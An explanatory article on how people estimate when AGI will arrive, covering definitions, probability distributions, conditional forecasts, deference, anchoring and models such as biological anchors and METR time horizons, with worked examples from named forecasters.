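# AGI timelines: how people estimate when AGI will arrive, and how much weight their estimates deserve

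## What does it mean to give a date for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An AGI timeline is an estimate of when such AI will arrive. AI researchers, company executives, survey panels and forecasting groups all publish timelines, and people who work on AI policy or safety rely on them when they choose projects and careers.

Published forecasts differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May 2026, the median expert put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. The gap partly reflects real disagreement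 about AI and half a year of extra evidence. But the two dates are also for different events and depend on different conditions, so the 23 years between them are a poor measure of how much the forecasters disagree.

### What is supposed to arrive

The Institute's survey gave its panel a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile human professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it replaces. Strictly, the panelists were forecasting the year in which more than half of them would agree that such a system exists.

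The AI Futures Project has mostly given up on the word. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) keeps "AGI" as a loose label for a bundle of milestones and forecasts the milestones one by one. Three of them matter most here:

- **Automated Coder (AC).** A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. In the group's model, AIs using 5% of the company's computing power must get as much coding done as the human coders would without any AI.
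- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** The company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A SAR has to qualify as an Automated Coder, and it also needs "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, equal to that of a staff made up entirely of copies of the company's best researcher.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model's version could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company.

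These definitions can't be ranked on a single scale with the panel's test. A SAR might fail the test because it is bad at tax law. A TED-AI could outperform every human expert and still fail because its owner kept it off the market or because it cost ten times a human wage. Definitions also differ in which humans they compare AI with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists an older survey definition that requires AI to do most professions as well as a *typical* human, a much lower bar than matching the 90th percentile or the top expert. The review concludes that much of the apparent disagreement about timelines comes from such differences in definition.

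The choice of definition can change the estimated time to AGI by a factor of two or three for anyone whose median is only a few years off, according to a 2026 post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. The post's thought experiment is to remove all the humans from a sector of the economy. In farming, output would fall to zero, since tractors do not plant by themselves. AI reaches "adequacy" in a sector when the machines could produce at least some output alone. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would hurt output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as already happens in chess, where a human partner makes the machine play worse. For AI research, the author expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Someone could reasonably call any of the three "full automation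 of AI research."

Some timelines give dates for AI's effects rather than its capabilities. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several such events: the first large effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. Someone who expects TED-AI in 2029 could expect any of these events years later, or think that some of them will never happen.

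The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues in *Broad Timelines* that "AGI" is a vague term but still useful for forecasting, at least while AGI is far off. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with superintelligence as the clear air above it. Hikers in the valley can sensibly talk about being inside the cloud and pack rope for it. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't say when they enter the cloud, although eventually they are plainly inside it. Ord thinks the term was already becoming hard to apply in early 2026, when a piece in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count as AGI.

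*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes the term more strongly, arguing that some definitions give both "yes" and "no" for the same system, depending on how one turns them into a test, and that more evidence about the system cannot fix this. Its example is the 2023 claim that an early frontier model showed "sparks" of AGI. People largely agreed about what the model did but kept arguing about whether it counted.

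Both points can be true, and which one matters more depends on the forecast. Five years of ambiguity about when AGI arrives is a small part of the uncertainty if someone's median is 2065, but may be most of it if their median is 2029. Exact definitions can also make a forecast less relevant. A forecast about automating 95% of remote jobs can end up depending on the few occupations that are hardest to automate, which may have little to do with why anyone asked.

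### What one number leaves out

Once we have settled what counts as AGI arriving, a timeline is a probability distribution over dates. It assigns some chance to next year, some to the year after, and so on, and usually some chance to never. "AGI in 2035" is a summary of that distribution, and people use phrases like this for several different summaries.

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster named Ines gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 25% by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035 and 75% by the end of 2048. She also gives a 15% chance that it never arrives, perhaps because a catastrophe or a permanent ban prevents it. That leaves a 10% chance that it arrives after 2048.

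| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Average chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 10% | 5% |
| 2029–2030 | 15% | 7.5% |
| 2031–2035 | 25% | 5% |
| 2036–2048 | 25% | 1.9% |
| After 2048 | 10% | – |
| Never | 15% | – |

Ines's **median** is 2035, the date by which she gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. Her **quartiles**, the dates for 25% and 75%, are 2030 and 2048. These are all **percentiles**, and others can be found the same way, but she has no 90th percentile because her probability of arrival never exceeds 85%.

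Her **mode**, the single most likely date, is in 2029–2030. That is at least five years before her median, and she gives a 75% chance that AGI will not have arrived by then. The mode and median differ because AGI cannot arrive in the past but could still be decades away. Her distribution therefore peaks early and has a long tail of later dates, which makes the median later than the mode.

Real forecasts have this shape. Ord describes one by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for AI at the level of top experts. The most likely year, or mode, was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Newspapers have confused the mode with the median when reporting on the AI Futures Project.

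Forecasters also differ most in the tail. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives its authors' dates for an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027, five months apart. Their medians, November 2027 and January 2030, were about two years apart. Their 90th percentiles, April 2030 and October 2070, were about 40 years apart, so someone who heard only the medians would miss how much they disagreed about the tail.

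"My timeline" can rarely refer to the average, or **mean**, date. *what do you mean by a two year agi timeline*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, explains that a mean needs a date for every possible outcome, and "never" has no date. Placing "never" at infinity makes the mean infinite even if its chance is only 1%, and leaving it without a value makes the mean undefined. Ines can work out a mean over only the cases where AGI arrives, but it depends heavily on the tail of late dates, which she knows almost nothing about. If her probabilities are spread evenly within each period, this conditional mean is about 2039 when her late arrivals average 2070, and about 2048 when they average 2150. Her median is 2035 in both cases. The post guesses that most people who name a year mean the median, as the main forecasting sites and surveys do.

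Even the median is misleading on its own. Ord notes that almost anyone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points of the distribution, which for Ines might be "a one in four chance by 2030, three in four by 2048". This also keeps people from arguing when they don't actually disagree. Ines believes both that "there is a real chance of AGI within four years" and that "it will more likely than not take longer than eight", although the two claims sound like opposing views.

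### Forecasts with an "if" in them

A **conditional forecast** gives the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. Two kinds of condition are very common in AGI timelines, and people often leave both out when they repeat the number.

Some forecasts give a date on the condition that AGI arrives at all. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the chance of AGI before 2100, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked them for the year, assuming AGI does arrive before 2100, and the median was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about half of 80%, or 40%, and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of a whole panel. The heading in the Institute's post leaves out the condition and gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Adding the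 condition to Ines's forecast makes her dates earlier. If she sets aside her 15% for "never", her median moves from the end of 2035 to the middle of 2034, and her upper quartile from 2048 to 2043.

The other common condition is about what people do. The November forecast from Lifland and colleagues assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", while they themselves call for a pause or a slower pace. These positions are consistent, just as a doctor can say that a patient will be dead in a year without treatment and then prescribe the treatment. The group had not always been clear about the assumption. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains in an appendix that their supplementary material had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of them were assuming there would be none. They settled on forecasting what happens if AI development goes as fast as is technically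 feasible.

The condition can change the figures a lot. Suppose Ines gives a 30% chance to a deliberate slowdown, and puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 22% with a slowdown and 62% without one. The weighted average (0.3 × 22% + 0.7 × 62%) is the 50% she started with. She could truthfully tell one audience 62% and another 50%, and someone who heard both figures but missed the "if" would think she had changed her mind.

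### What stands behind the number

Suppose two people both give 2035 as their date for AGI. One heard the year on a podcast and thought it sounded about right. That is a **casual estimate**, a number given with little preparation, often from intuition or from what others have said. The other, Ines, spent a month on the question, chose a definition, wrote down a probability distribution and can give her reasons. She has made a **considered forecast**. Their dates will be equally accurate whenever AGI arrives.

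It is often hard to tell which sort of number someone is giving. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke (2022) suspected that only a small fraction of the people who state timelines had worked out their own view, and suggested that people say whether they have. In one of Clarke's model answers, the speaker spent half an hour putting their own numbers into a well-known forecasting framework, got a median of 2030, and doesn't know whether they accept the framework's assumptions. In another, the speaker adopts the timeline of the researcher who seems to have thought about it most.

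That second person is practising **deference**, which means adopting or leaning towards an estimate because of who holds it. A person's **independent impression** is the view they would have without deference. Michael Aird (2021) explains in *Independent impressions* that this view can take account of other people's reasons, but not the mere fact that they hold a belief. If a colleague tells Ines that AI companies are running out of training data, and she looks into it, agrees and moves her median to a later date, the new median is still her independent impression. If she moves it because the colleague is usually right about such things, she has deferred. Her **all-things-considered view** is what she believes after giving weight to other people's opinions, and Aird thinks she should act on that view.

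Forecasters often mix the two within a single estimate. One input to Kokotajlo's August forecast was the time it took for AI's boost to programmers' speed to double. Surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, after a correction, suggested about three and a half months. Kokotajlo used five, which Lifland and colleagues say was partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that the doubling was slower. The two are also harder to separate in practice than in theory. A commenter under Clarke's post warned that people who believe a technical argument has changed their view have often just found a respectable excuse to trust the person making it. Another pointed out that "deferring" can mean either adopting someone's probability outright or only moving towards it.

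At the AI Futures Project, an "all-things-considered" forecast also corrects for faults in the forecaster's own model. In December 2025, Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030 for an Automated Coder. Lifland's all-things-considered median was later, mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible data shortage, according to the AI Futures Project. Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides.

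People revise all of these views as evidence comes in, which is called **updating** when it means changing a probability. Suppose you expect a friend for dinner at seven and are 90% sure she will be on time. At half past six you notice that your street is fairly busy. This is weak evidence of traffic on her route and should lower your estimate by a few points at most, so if you turn the oven off and plan for eight, you have **over-updated**. Then she texts that she is only now leaving work, an hour away. If you still serve dinner at seven, you have **under-updated**.

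One person can easily make both mistakes. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people reacted too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. They didn't study AI, but the finding may apply to people who follow AI news, since they get weak signals nearly every day and a strong one now and then. Mowshowitz saw both errors in November 2026, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Mowshowitz argued that many of the people who then shortened their timelines were only catching up with evidence they should have acted on months before, and that some had now gone too far.

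More work on a forecast does not guarantee a better date. One version of the model that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 gave a median of December 2028 for a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland said 2030, based on little more than an instinct that the model must have unknown faults. By the end of the year, the group had found that the model left out diminishing returns to software research and had a bug. Lifland thought that 2030 now looked closer to the truth. Then came the forecast of November 2026, with a SAR likely in 2027. If that holds, the faulty model's date may turn out to be more accurate than Lifland's.

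The work made it possible to find the model's faults. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the date for a superhuman coder became about five years later in the version it compared most closely, and the group could identify the causes. About two of those years were due to a smaller boost from AI doing AI research, and roughly one each to new parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the computing power that experiments use.

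## How do people arrive at a personal estimate?

Few people who state a timeline have a model that others could check for errors. The rest start from an impression of the latest AI, a comparison with an older technology, a list of things AI still can't do, a figure from someone they respect, or a line on a chart, and most of them mix several of these. Some have publicly described how they got from there to a year. They are probably more careful than average, so the weaknesses they admit to are likely to be common.

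### Impressions, comparisons and missing abilities

People's gut feelings about recent systems depend on which ones they have used, and for what. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models, for jobs like tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten, and the experience lengthened his timelines. He also described giving a coding assistant a vague request and getting a working application ten minutes later, which made him think that people really were building intelligent machines. Someone who had tried only one of these tasks would probably have arrived at a different date.

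Impressions also change with each new release. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts how many people, including its narrator, got very excited about the first reasoning models (systems trained to work through a problem before answering) and then changed their minds back during 2025. Rob Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, then admitted that his explainer on why timelines were getting longer might be the worst-timed thing he had ever published. People can update a gut feeling quickly, but they usually don't define AGI when they give one, and an impressive demonstration doesn't show how many years the remaining work will take.

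People can base an estimate on a **reference class**, a set of past cases that resemble the one in question, such as earlier technologies. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used a single case, the personal computer, to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to actually doing half of them. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable in them. AI has so far spread faster, so Alexander put his median at 10 years, a figure he hoped experts wouldn't object to too strongly. The 20 years comes from the history of the computer, but halving it rather than quartering it is a guess, and so is choosing computers over, say, electricity.

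Other people list what AI still lacks and estimate how long each item will take. In an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, told Patel that AI agents were not yet good enough to employ like an intern. They weren't intelligent enough, used computers badly and had no continual learning, so they couldn't remember what someone taught them on the job. He thought fixing all this would take about a decade. Patel replied that he could list the gaps too, but had no idea whether continual learning would take 5, 10 or 50 years. Karpathy said he was relying on intuition and 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail. The problems seemed tractable but difficult to him, and "if I just average it out, it just feels like a decade". In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz considered the same gaps but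 thought many could be solved quickly, and he called a decade "an eternity".

In his June essay, Patel based his estimates on how long progress in language models had taken. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028. He reasoned that computer use was where language had been at the time of GPT-2, and that it took four years to get from GPT-2 to the far more useful GPT-4. For AI that learns on the job as well as a person, he said 2032, seven years away, because a lot had happened in the seven years since GPT-1 was new. A forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, roughly agreed about the taxes but expected on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, arguing that AI would by then be speeding up the research needed to produce it. Their four-year gap came from a view about the speed of research, which wasn't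 on the list of missing abilities.

Patel later moved towards that view. In December 2025 he still called himself "moderately bearish in the short term" in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. By November 2026, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he expected superintelligence by 2030. He still thought the models' poor ability to learn held them back at work, but he now argued for the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the AI that does the next round of research.

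### Borrowed figures, trend lines and a long argument

Adopting a respected person's estimate is easy and often sensible, since that person may have worked on the question for years. But someone who adopts the number without the reasons behind it can't tell how new evidence should change it. People can also adopt others' views unintentionally. One commenter on *Broad Timelines* tries not to defer to others in the probabilities they state, but admits that their own view came from talking to many people.

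AI alignment researcher Abram Demski wrote in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a July 2025 written debate with fellow researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, that for several years his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median time to superintelligence was decades after conversations with Benson-Tilsen, but less than ten years after conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo. His estimates had become shorter on average, and a new reasoning model and *AI 2027* had recently moved him towards shorter timelines. He entered the debate partly to find out whether he could defend that position or would switch again.

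He initially put the chance of superintelligence by around 2030 at about 50%, though Benson-Tilsen sometimes quoted his estimate as 60%. Benson-Tilsen's own estimate was about 1% or less.

Demski's first argument was a trend line. He matched each model's writing with a level of schooling:

- GPT-1 (2018): elementary school
- GPT-2 (2019): middle school
- GPT-3 (2020): high school
- GPT-4 (2023): undergraduate
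- Claude 3 Opus (2024): graduate school

If the trend continues, AI will soon pass the best humans in every field. Benson-Tilsen objected that these models had learned mainly from human writing, so their progress might stall somewhere in the human range. Demski agreed that this defeated his argument as written, but he kept his conclusion on the grounds that AI companies had already found two new training methods when the old ones were no longer enough. The first trained models on human judgements of their answers. The second used problems whose answers a computer can check, so human skill no longer limited them.

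Benson-Tilsen argued that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas that a computer doesn't contain by default. He saw no strong evidence that researchers had found most of them, and concluded that nobody could justify putting most of their probability on AGI arriving in the next few years. He compared extrapolating the trend line to watching the number of horses pulling a carriage keep doubling, and predicting a horse-drawn carriage that can tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that much more powerful, but it took several inventions that had nothing to do with horses.

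Demski worried that this was a "god of the gaps" argument, in which "creativity" keeps shrinking to whatever AI hasn't done yet. They also disagreed about the reference class. Benson-Tilsen thought the missing ideas were the kind most researchers never have. Demski answered that fields differ, and that an ordinary algorithm often gets 10 or 100 times faster when someone sits down to improve it. He thought the obvious comparison for future AI progress was past AI progress, and added that AI researchers who fail can always try again.

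None of this changed Demski's estimate much, but writing down what would have to happen did. Big new training methods had been arriving about once every two years, so he expected only one or two more before AI assistants began to speed up research substantially. Either those had to be enough, or building bigger models had to be enough before the money for them ran out around 2028. Looking at it that way, he thought he was "down to something like 30%".

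Demski's new figure rests on a clearer argument than his old one. The change is also what we would expect from his opening admission, since he had just spent weeks talking with Benson-Tilsen, and he can't easily tell how much of it came from the argument and how much from the company. Some of the evidence has changed since then, too. Demski complained that when he asked models to prove new theorems, their proofs contained basic errors that were getting harder to spot. In explaining how timelines changed in 2026, Wiblin discusses a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, among other developments.

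### Forty hours on one forecast

Most people who combine several routes do it in their heads. Ben, a self-described non-expert, spent about 40 hours doing it in writing in the early 2020s and published every step in *My attempt to think about AI timelines*. Ben forecast the arrival of AGI and of transformative AI. AGI was defined as AI that can do "a significant fraction of cognitive tasks" as well as any human, at no greater cost. Transformative AI meant AI that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Both forecasts assumed that no global catastrophe or other strange event, apart from AI itself, would intervene.

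Ben began with an inside view, meaning Ben's own reasoning about AI. Ben first asked whether AGI would be transformative. Ben gave a 90% chance that it would cause no global catastrophe, a 70% chance that, without a catastrophe, it would cause no extraordinary economic growth, and a 90% chance that, with neither, it would have no other effect of that size. These multiply to a 57% chance that AGI would *not* be transformative.

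Ben split the other 43% in two. Ben gave a 30% chance that neural networks would "basically work", and for that case used a more cautious version of a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which starts from how much computing power it might take to train transformative AI. For the remaining 70%, Ben wrote down gut feelings, such as a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a 50% chance by 2200.

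Next came an outside view, which for Ben meant a weighted average of other people's forecasts:

| Source of the forecast | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cotra's model, with her own numbers | 20% |
| Tom Davidson's model, which uses reference classes of past technologies | 20% |
| Davidson's model again, using only the class most like transformative AI | 30% |
| A 2016 survey of AI researchers | 10% |
| Two people with short timelines, one of them Kokotajlo | 10% |
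| One person with long timelines, with the probabilities halved | 10% |

Ben then listed biases that might have affected these forecasts, cancelled some against others and corrected for the rest by feel. The corrections shifted the inside-view forecast later by three years and raised its probabilities by a tenth, and they shifted the outside-view forecast later by seven years. The final forecast gave 20% weight to the corrected inside view, 40% to the corrected outside view and 40% to the uncorrected outside view, which Ben included because the corrections seemed rather subjective. Ben filled in the years up to 2030 by judgement.

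The result was a 5% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. For AGI, the figures were 7%, 25% and 43%. Before starting, Ben had made a rough guess of about 2070 for the median arrival of transformative AI. Afterwards, the median was beyond 2100.

Ben wasn't sure he really believed any of it, and found it hard to take seriously even a 5% chance that the economy would be growing by 20% a year from 2030. He also warned that the numbers weren't robust and probably contained mistakes. Nearly all the outside forecasts came from the community of people who already worried about AI risk, and Ben had formed his inside view in that same community. Half of the outside view came from one person's method.

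Readers objected to the 57%. One thought even 10% was hard to justify, given what cheap, mass-produced intelligent labour could do. Another noticed that Ben deferred heavily to others on when AGI would arrive but hardly at all on whether it would matter. Ben replied that the definition of AGI, still unsettled after 40 hours of work, might have been too weak. With a stronger definition, Ben would have estimated a later arrival and a much higher chance that AGI would be transformative.

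But the disputed figure had a limited effect on Ben's final answer. His inside view gave transformative AI about a 20% chance by 2100. Raising the chance that AGI would be transformative from 43% to 90% would roughly double that estimate, to about 42%. Since the inside view carried only a fifth of the weight, the final answer would rise by four or five percentage points. The remaining four fifths depended on which of other people's forecasts Ben chose, and he hadn't searched for them thoroughly.

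### Reasons plus respect for experts

Alexander's own timeline is a looser mixture. In June 2026 he defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, assuming no catastrophe or international pause.

He argues mainly from the rapid growth METR has measured in AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. He thinks this trend will reach human level near the early end of his range. AI can already answer questions in quantum physics, so he thinks it is clever enough for most office work and fails because it gets confused, makes things up, and is bad at acting on its own and understanding its situation. AGI could come sooner if AI improves itself, or later if computing power runs short from about 2028 or current methods have some deeper limit. He leaves some probability for dates after 2045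 because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything" and because some intelligent people expect AI to develop like an ordinary technology.

Alexander then adds that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project. Its members disagree, so he still has to choose, and he sides with Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. He says this is because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, can't fully follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow research, and has "cowardly Outside View reasons". Not fully following an argument is a fair reason not to rely on it, but it isn't evidence that the argument is wrong. Alexander had also worked on *AI 2027* with both men, so his agreement with the group is weaker evidence than an outsider's would be.

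His account shows what should change his estimate. His own argument would be weaker if METR measured a slowdown, and the part he borrowed from Lifland would be weaker if Lifland changed his mind.

### Ten seconds, an hour and a month

Ines, the invented forecaster whose median was 2035, started with a quick guess. In late 2026, a colleague asked her when AGI would arrive. She thought for ten seconds and, without working out a probability distribution, said "2035" because she remembered Karpathy saying in 2025 that it was a decade away.

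That evening she spends an hour on the question. She defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and realises that Karpathy had been talking about agents good enough to employ as interns. She considers two possibilities, that current methods are enough and that AGI needs new ideas. She also replaces the single year with a range, "probably 2030 to 2045". She starts at 2035 and moves earlier and later until the dates feel unlikely, so she never asks whether 2035 is a good place to start.

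Over the following month she works on the tails of her estimate. She learns from Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that the researcher Ege Erdil gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, although his median for full automation is 2040. She had assumed a late median meant almost no chance of an early arrival, and she now raises her probability of AGI by the end of 2028 to 10%. She also assigns 15% to AGI never arriving.

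She also checks whether her numbers are consistent. She gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and another 25% chance of arriving in the next five years. So if 2030 ends without AGI, she should think it has a one in three chance of arriving by the end of 2035 (25 of the remaining 75 points). Demski and Patel both argued in 2025 that the chance per year would drop sharply after about 2030, because spending on computing power can't keep growing so fast. After thinking through her reasons, Ines decides that one in three is still reasonable.

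Finally, she checks her 2035 figure by calculating it from her two alternatives. She gives AGI an 80% chance by 2035 if current methods are enough and a 30% chance if it needs new ideas. She thinks there is a 60% chance that current methods are enough, so the total is 60% (0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30%). That would bring her median forward to about 2033, which feels too early. She rereads the case for missing ideas, finds it stronger than she remembered, and lowers the chance that current methods are enough to 40%. The total is now exactly 50%, and she stops.

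After a month of honest work, her median is still 2035. This is an example of **anchoring**, the tendency to stay too close to the first number one considers. Every step was defensible, but she looked for a reason to change an input only when the result disagreed with her first guess. If the first calculation had come to 50%, she would have left the 60-40 split alone. The month gave her hardly any new reason to believe in 2035, though it did give her a definition, an estimate of the chance of early arrival and a set of assumptions that other people can challenge.

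The case against trusting deliberation is that it may only find reasons for what someone already thought. Some forecasters report experiences that look like this. Demski lost his first argument but kept his forecast, at least for a while. Alexander noticed something similar in his estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. He had put it at 20% before he thought a pause in AI development was realistic. Later he gave a pause a 40% chance, which by simple arithmetic should have cut his estimate to about 12%, but he left it at 20%. He had reasons, for instance that a pause might only delay the danger, but he acknowledged that he might be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

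People who work on an estimate for a long time sometimes end up far from their first guess, though. Demski's probability fell by 20 points, and Ben's median moved to a date more than 30 years later. Ben's change may not have been an improvement, because Cotra, who built one of the models behind the forecast, reported in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her own timelines had become considerably shorter. She also recalled that her probabilities "bounced around quite a lot" when she published her model, and that she would have given meaningfully different answers on different days.

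Ines could have learned more from her month by writing down the 60% and the other inputs before working out what they implied, and then looking just as hard for reasons to raise the 60% as to lower it. She could also have asked a friend who had never heard her say "2035" to choose the inputs.

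## How do forecasting models turn evidence into a date?

Ines could change her 60% to 40% without anyone noticing, because she did the calculation in private. People who build a forecasting model write the calculation down, usually as a spreadsheet or a program, so that others can change an input and see how far the date moves. Most models of AGI timelines have the same basic design. The forecaster picks something that grows as AI improves, measures how fast it is growing, decides how much of it AGI would require, and calculates when the trend will reach that amount.

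One simple way to get a date is to extrapolate AI revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing roughly fourfold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of today's world economy, around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation a little weight but admits it is somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. It is also unclear how much revenue would count as AGI. More elaborate models have the same two problems, because the trend may not continue and forecasters have to choose what level counts as AGI.

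### Biological anchors

The best-known timelines model of the early 2020s, and one of those Ben borrowed, was Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". Its growing quantity was computing power, and the human brain set the finish line. The roboticist Hans Moravec had tried something similar in 1988, comparing computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to *train* a network as capable as a brain. Her method, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* and a February 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describe it, went roughly like this:

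1. Estimate how much computation the brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much. Cotra made several estimates and took a weighted average. They differed, for instance, in whether the AI would have to plan over seconds or over years, and one started from all the computation done by animal brains in the course of evolution.
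3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for **algorithmic progress**, meaning better methods that train an equally good model with less computation.
4. Project how much computation companies will be able to afford, given falling chip prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which they can afford enough.

Forecasters often combine the third and fourth steps into one quantity, **effective compute**, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. In 2020, the largest AI models fell short of Cotra's requirement by a factor of around a trillion.

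Her median estimate for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, and said this was largely because she had thought more and talked to more people, rather than because of events in the world.

The retrospective traced the original model's late date mainly to its assumption about algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that methods would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but later data from the research group Epoch AI put the figure at about 3. Because of this and smaller errors in the same direction, the model had effective compute growing by a factor of 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of 10.7. At a constant 10.7, a trillionfold gap closes in less than 12 years, instead of about 22 at 3.6. Cotra's forecasts of chip prices and AI spending were fairly accurate. The anchors hardly mattered, although critics had mostly focused on them and some were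 very strange. The high and low ones cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the result.

Cotra's estimate of 1.3-fold a year came mainly from one study, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012. That amount had halved every 16 months, so methods were improving about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered the figure because many researchers had been working directly on that narrow test, and she expected slower progress towards a transformative model. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and AlexNet's task was easy. Her adjustment therefore went the wrong way, but it wasn't the main problem, because even at 1.7-fold a year the gap would have taken about 18 years to close, which is still far too slow. She had warned readers that she had spent less time on this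 component than on the model's other three main ones.

The design of Cotra's model has held up better than the date it first produced. Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Davidson's version in 2025, it gave 2030. That is close to what many forecasters now believe, although it can't count as a success until AGI arrives. In 2020, few people would have believed a date in the early 2030s, and if Cotra's spreadsheet had produced one, she might have looked for a mistake somewhere else, as Ines did. But she had little room to choose this input, since she knew of only two studies that had tried to measure it.

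The original model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now typically forecast. One reason, as another AI researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, had pointed out, was that it used single values for inputs like algorithmic efficiency, which nobody knew precisely. With a range of values for these inputs, the same model would have given early dates a much higher probability, even if its central estimate was still wrong.

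### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

The AI Futures Project extrapolates AI's performance on a test, which it thinks is now a better way to estimate the point at which AI becomes AGI than comparing computers with brains. Its preferred test, at least until August 2026, was METR's time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI agent's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long the successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR plots the agent's success against the human time and fits an S-shaped curve, which falls as the tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Its 80% horizon, defined the same way, is shorter.

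A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and a quarter, the model always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and the people who set the times had no more background knowledge than a new hire. An AI with an eight-hour horizon is therefore a long way from being able to do an experienced employee's job for a day.

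The horizon's measured growth rate depends on the starting year. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, the 50% horizon doubled about every 7 months from 2019 on. It doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. A forecaster has to decide which of these rates will continue. The post *METR Time Horizons* attributed the recent speed to companies using far more computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a large part of the budget and could no longer expand so fast.

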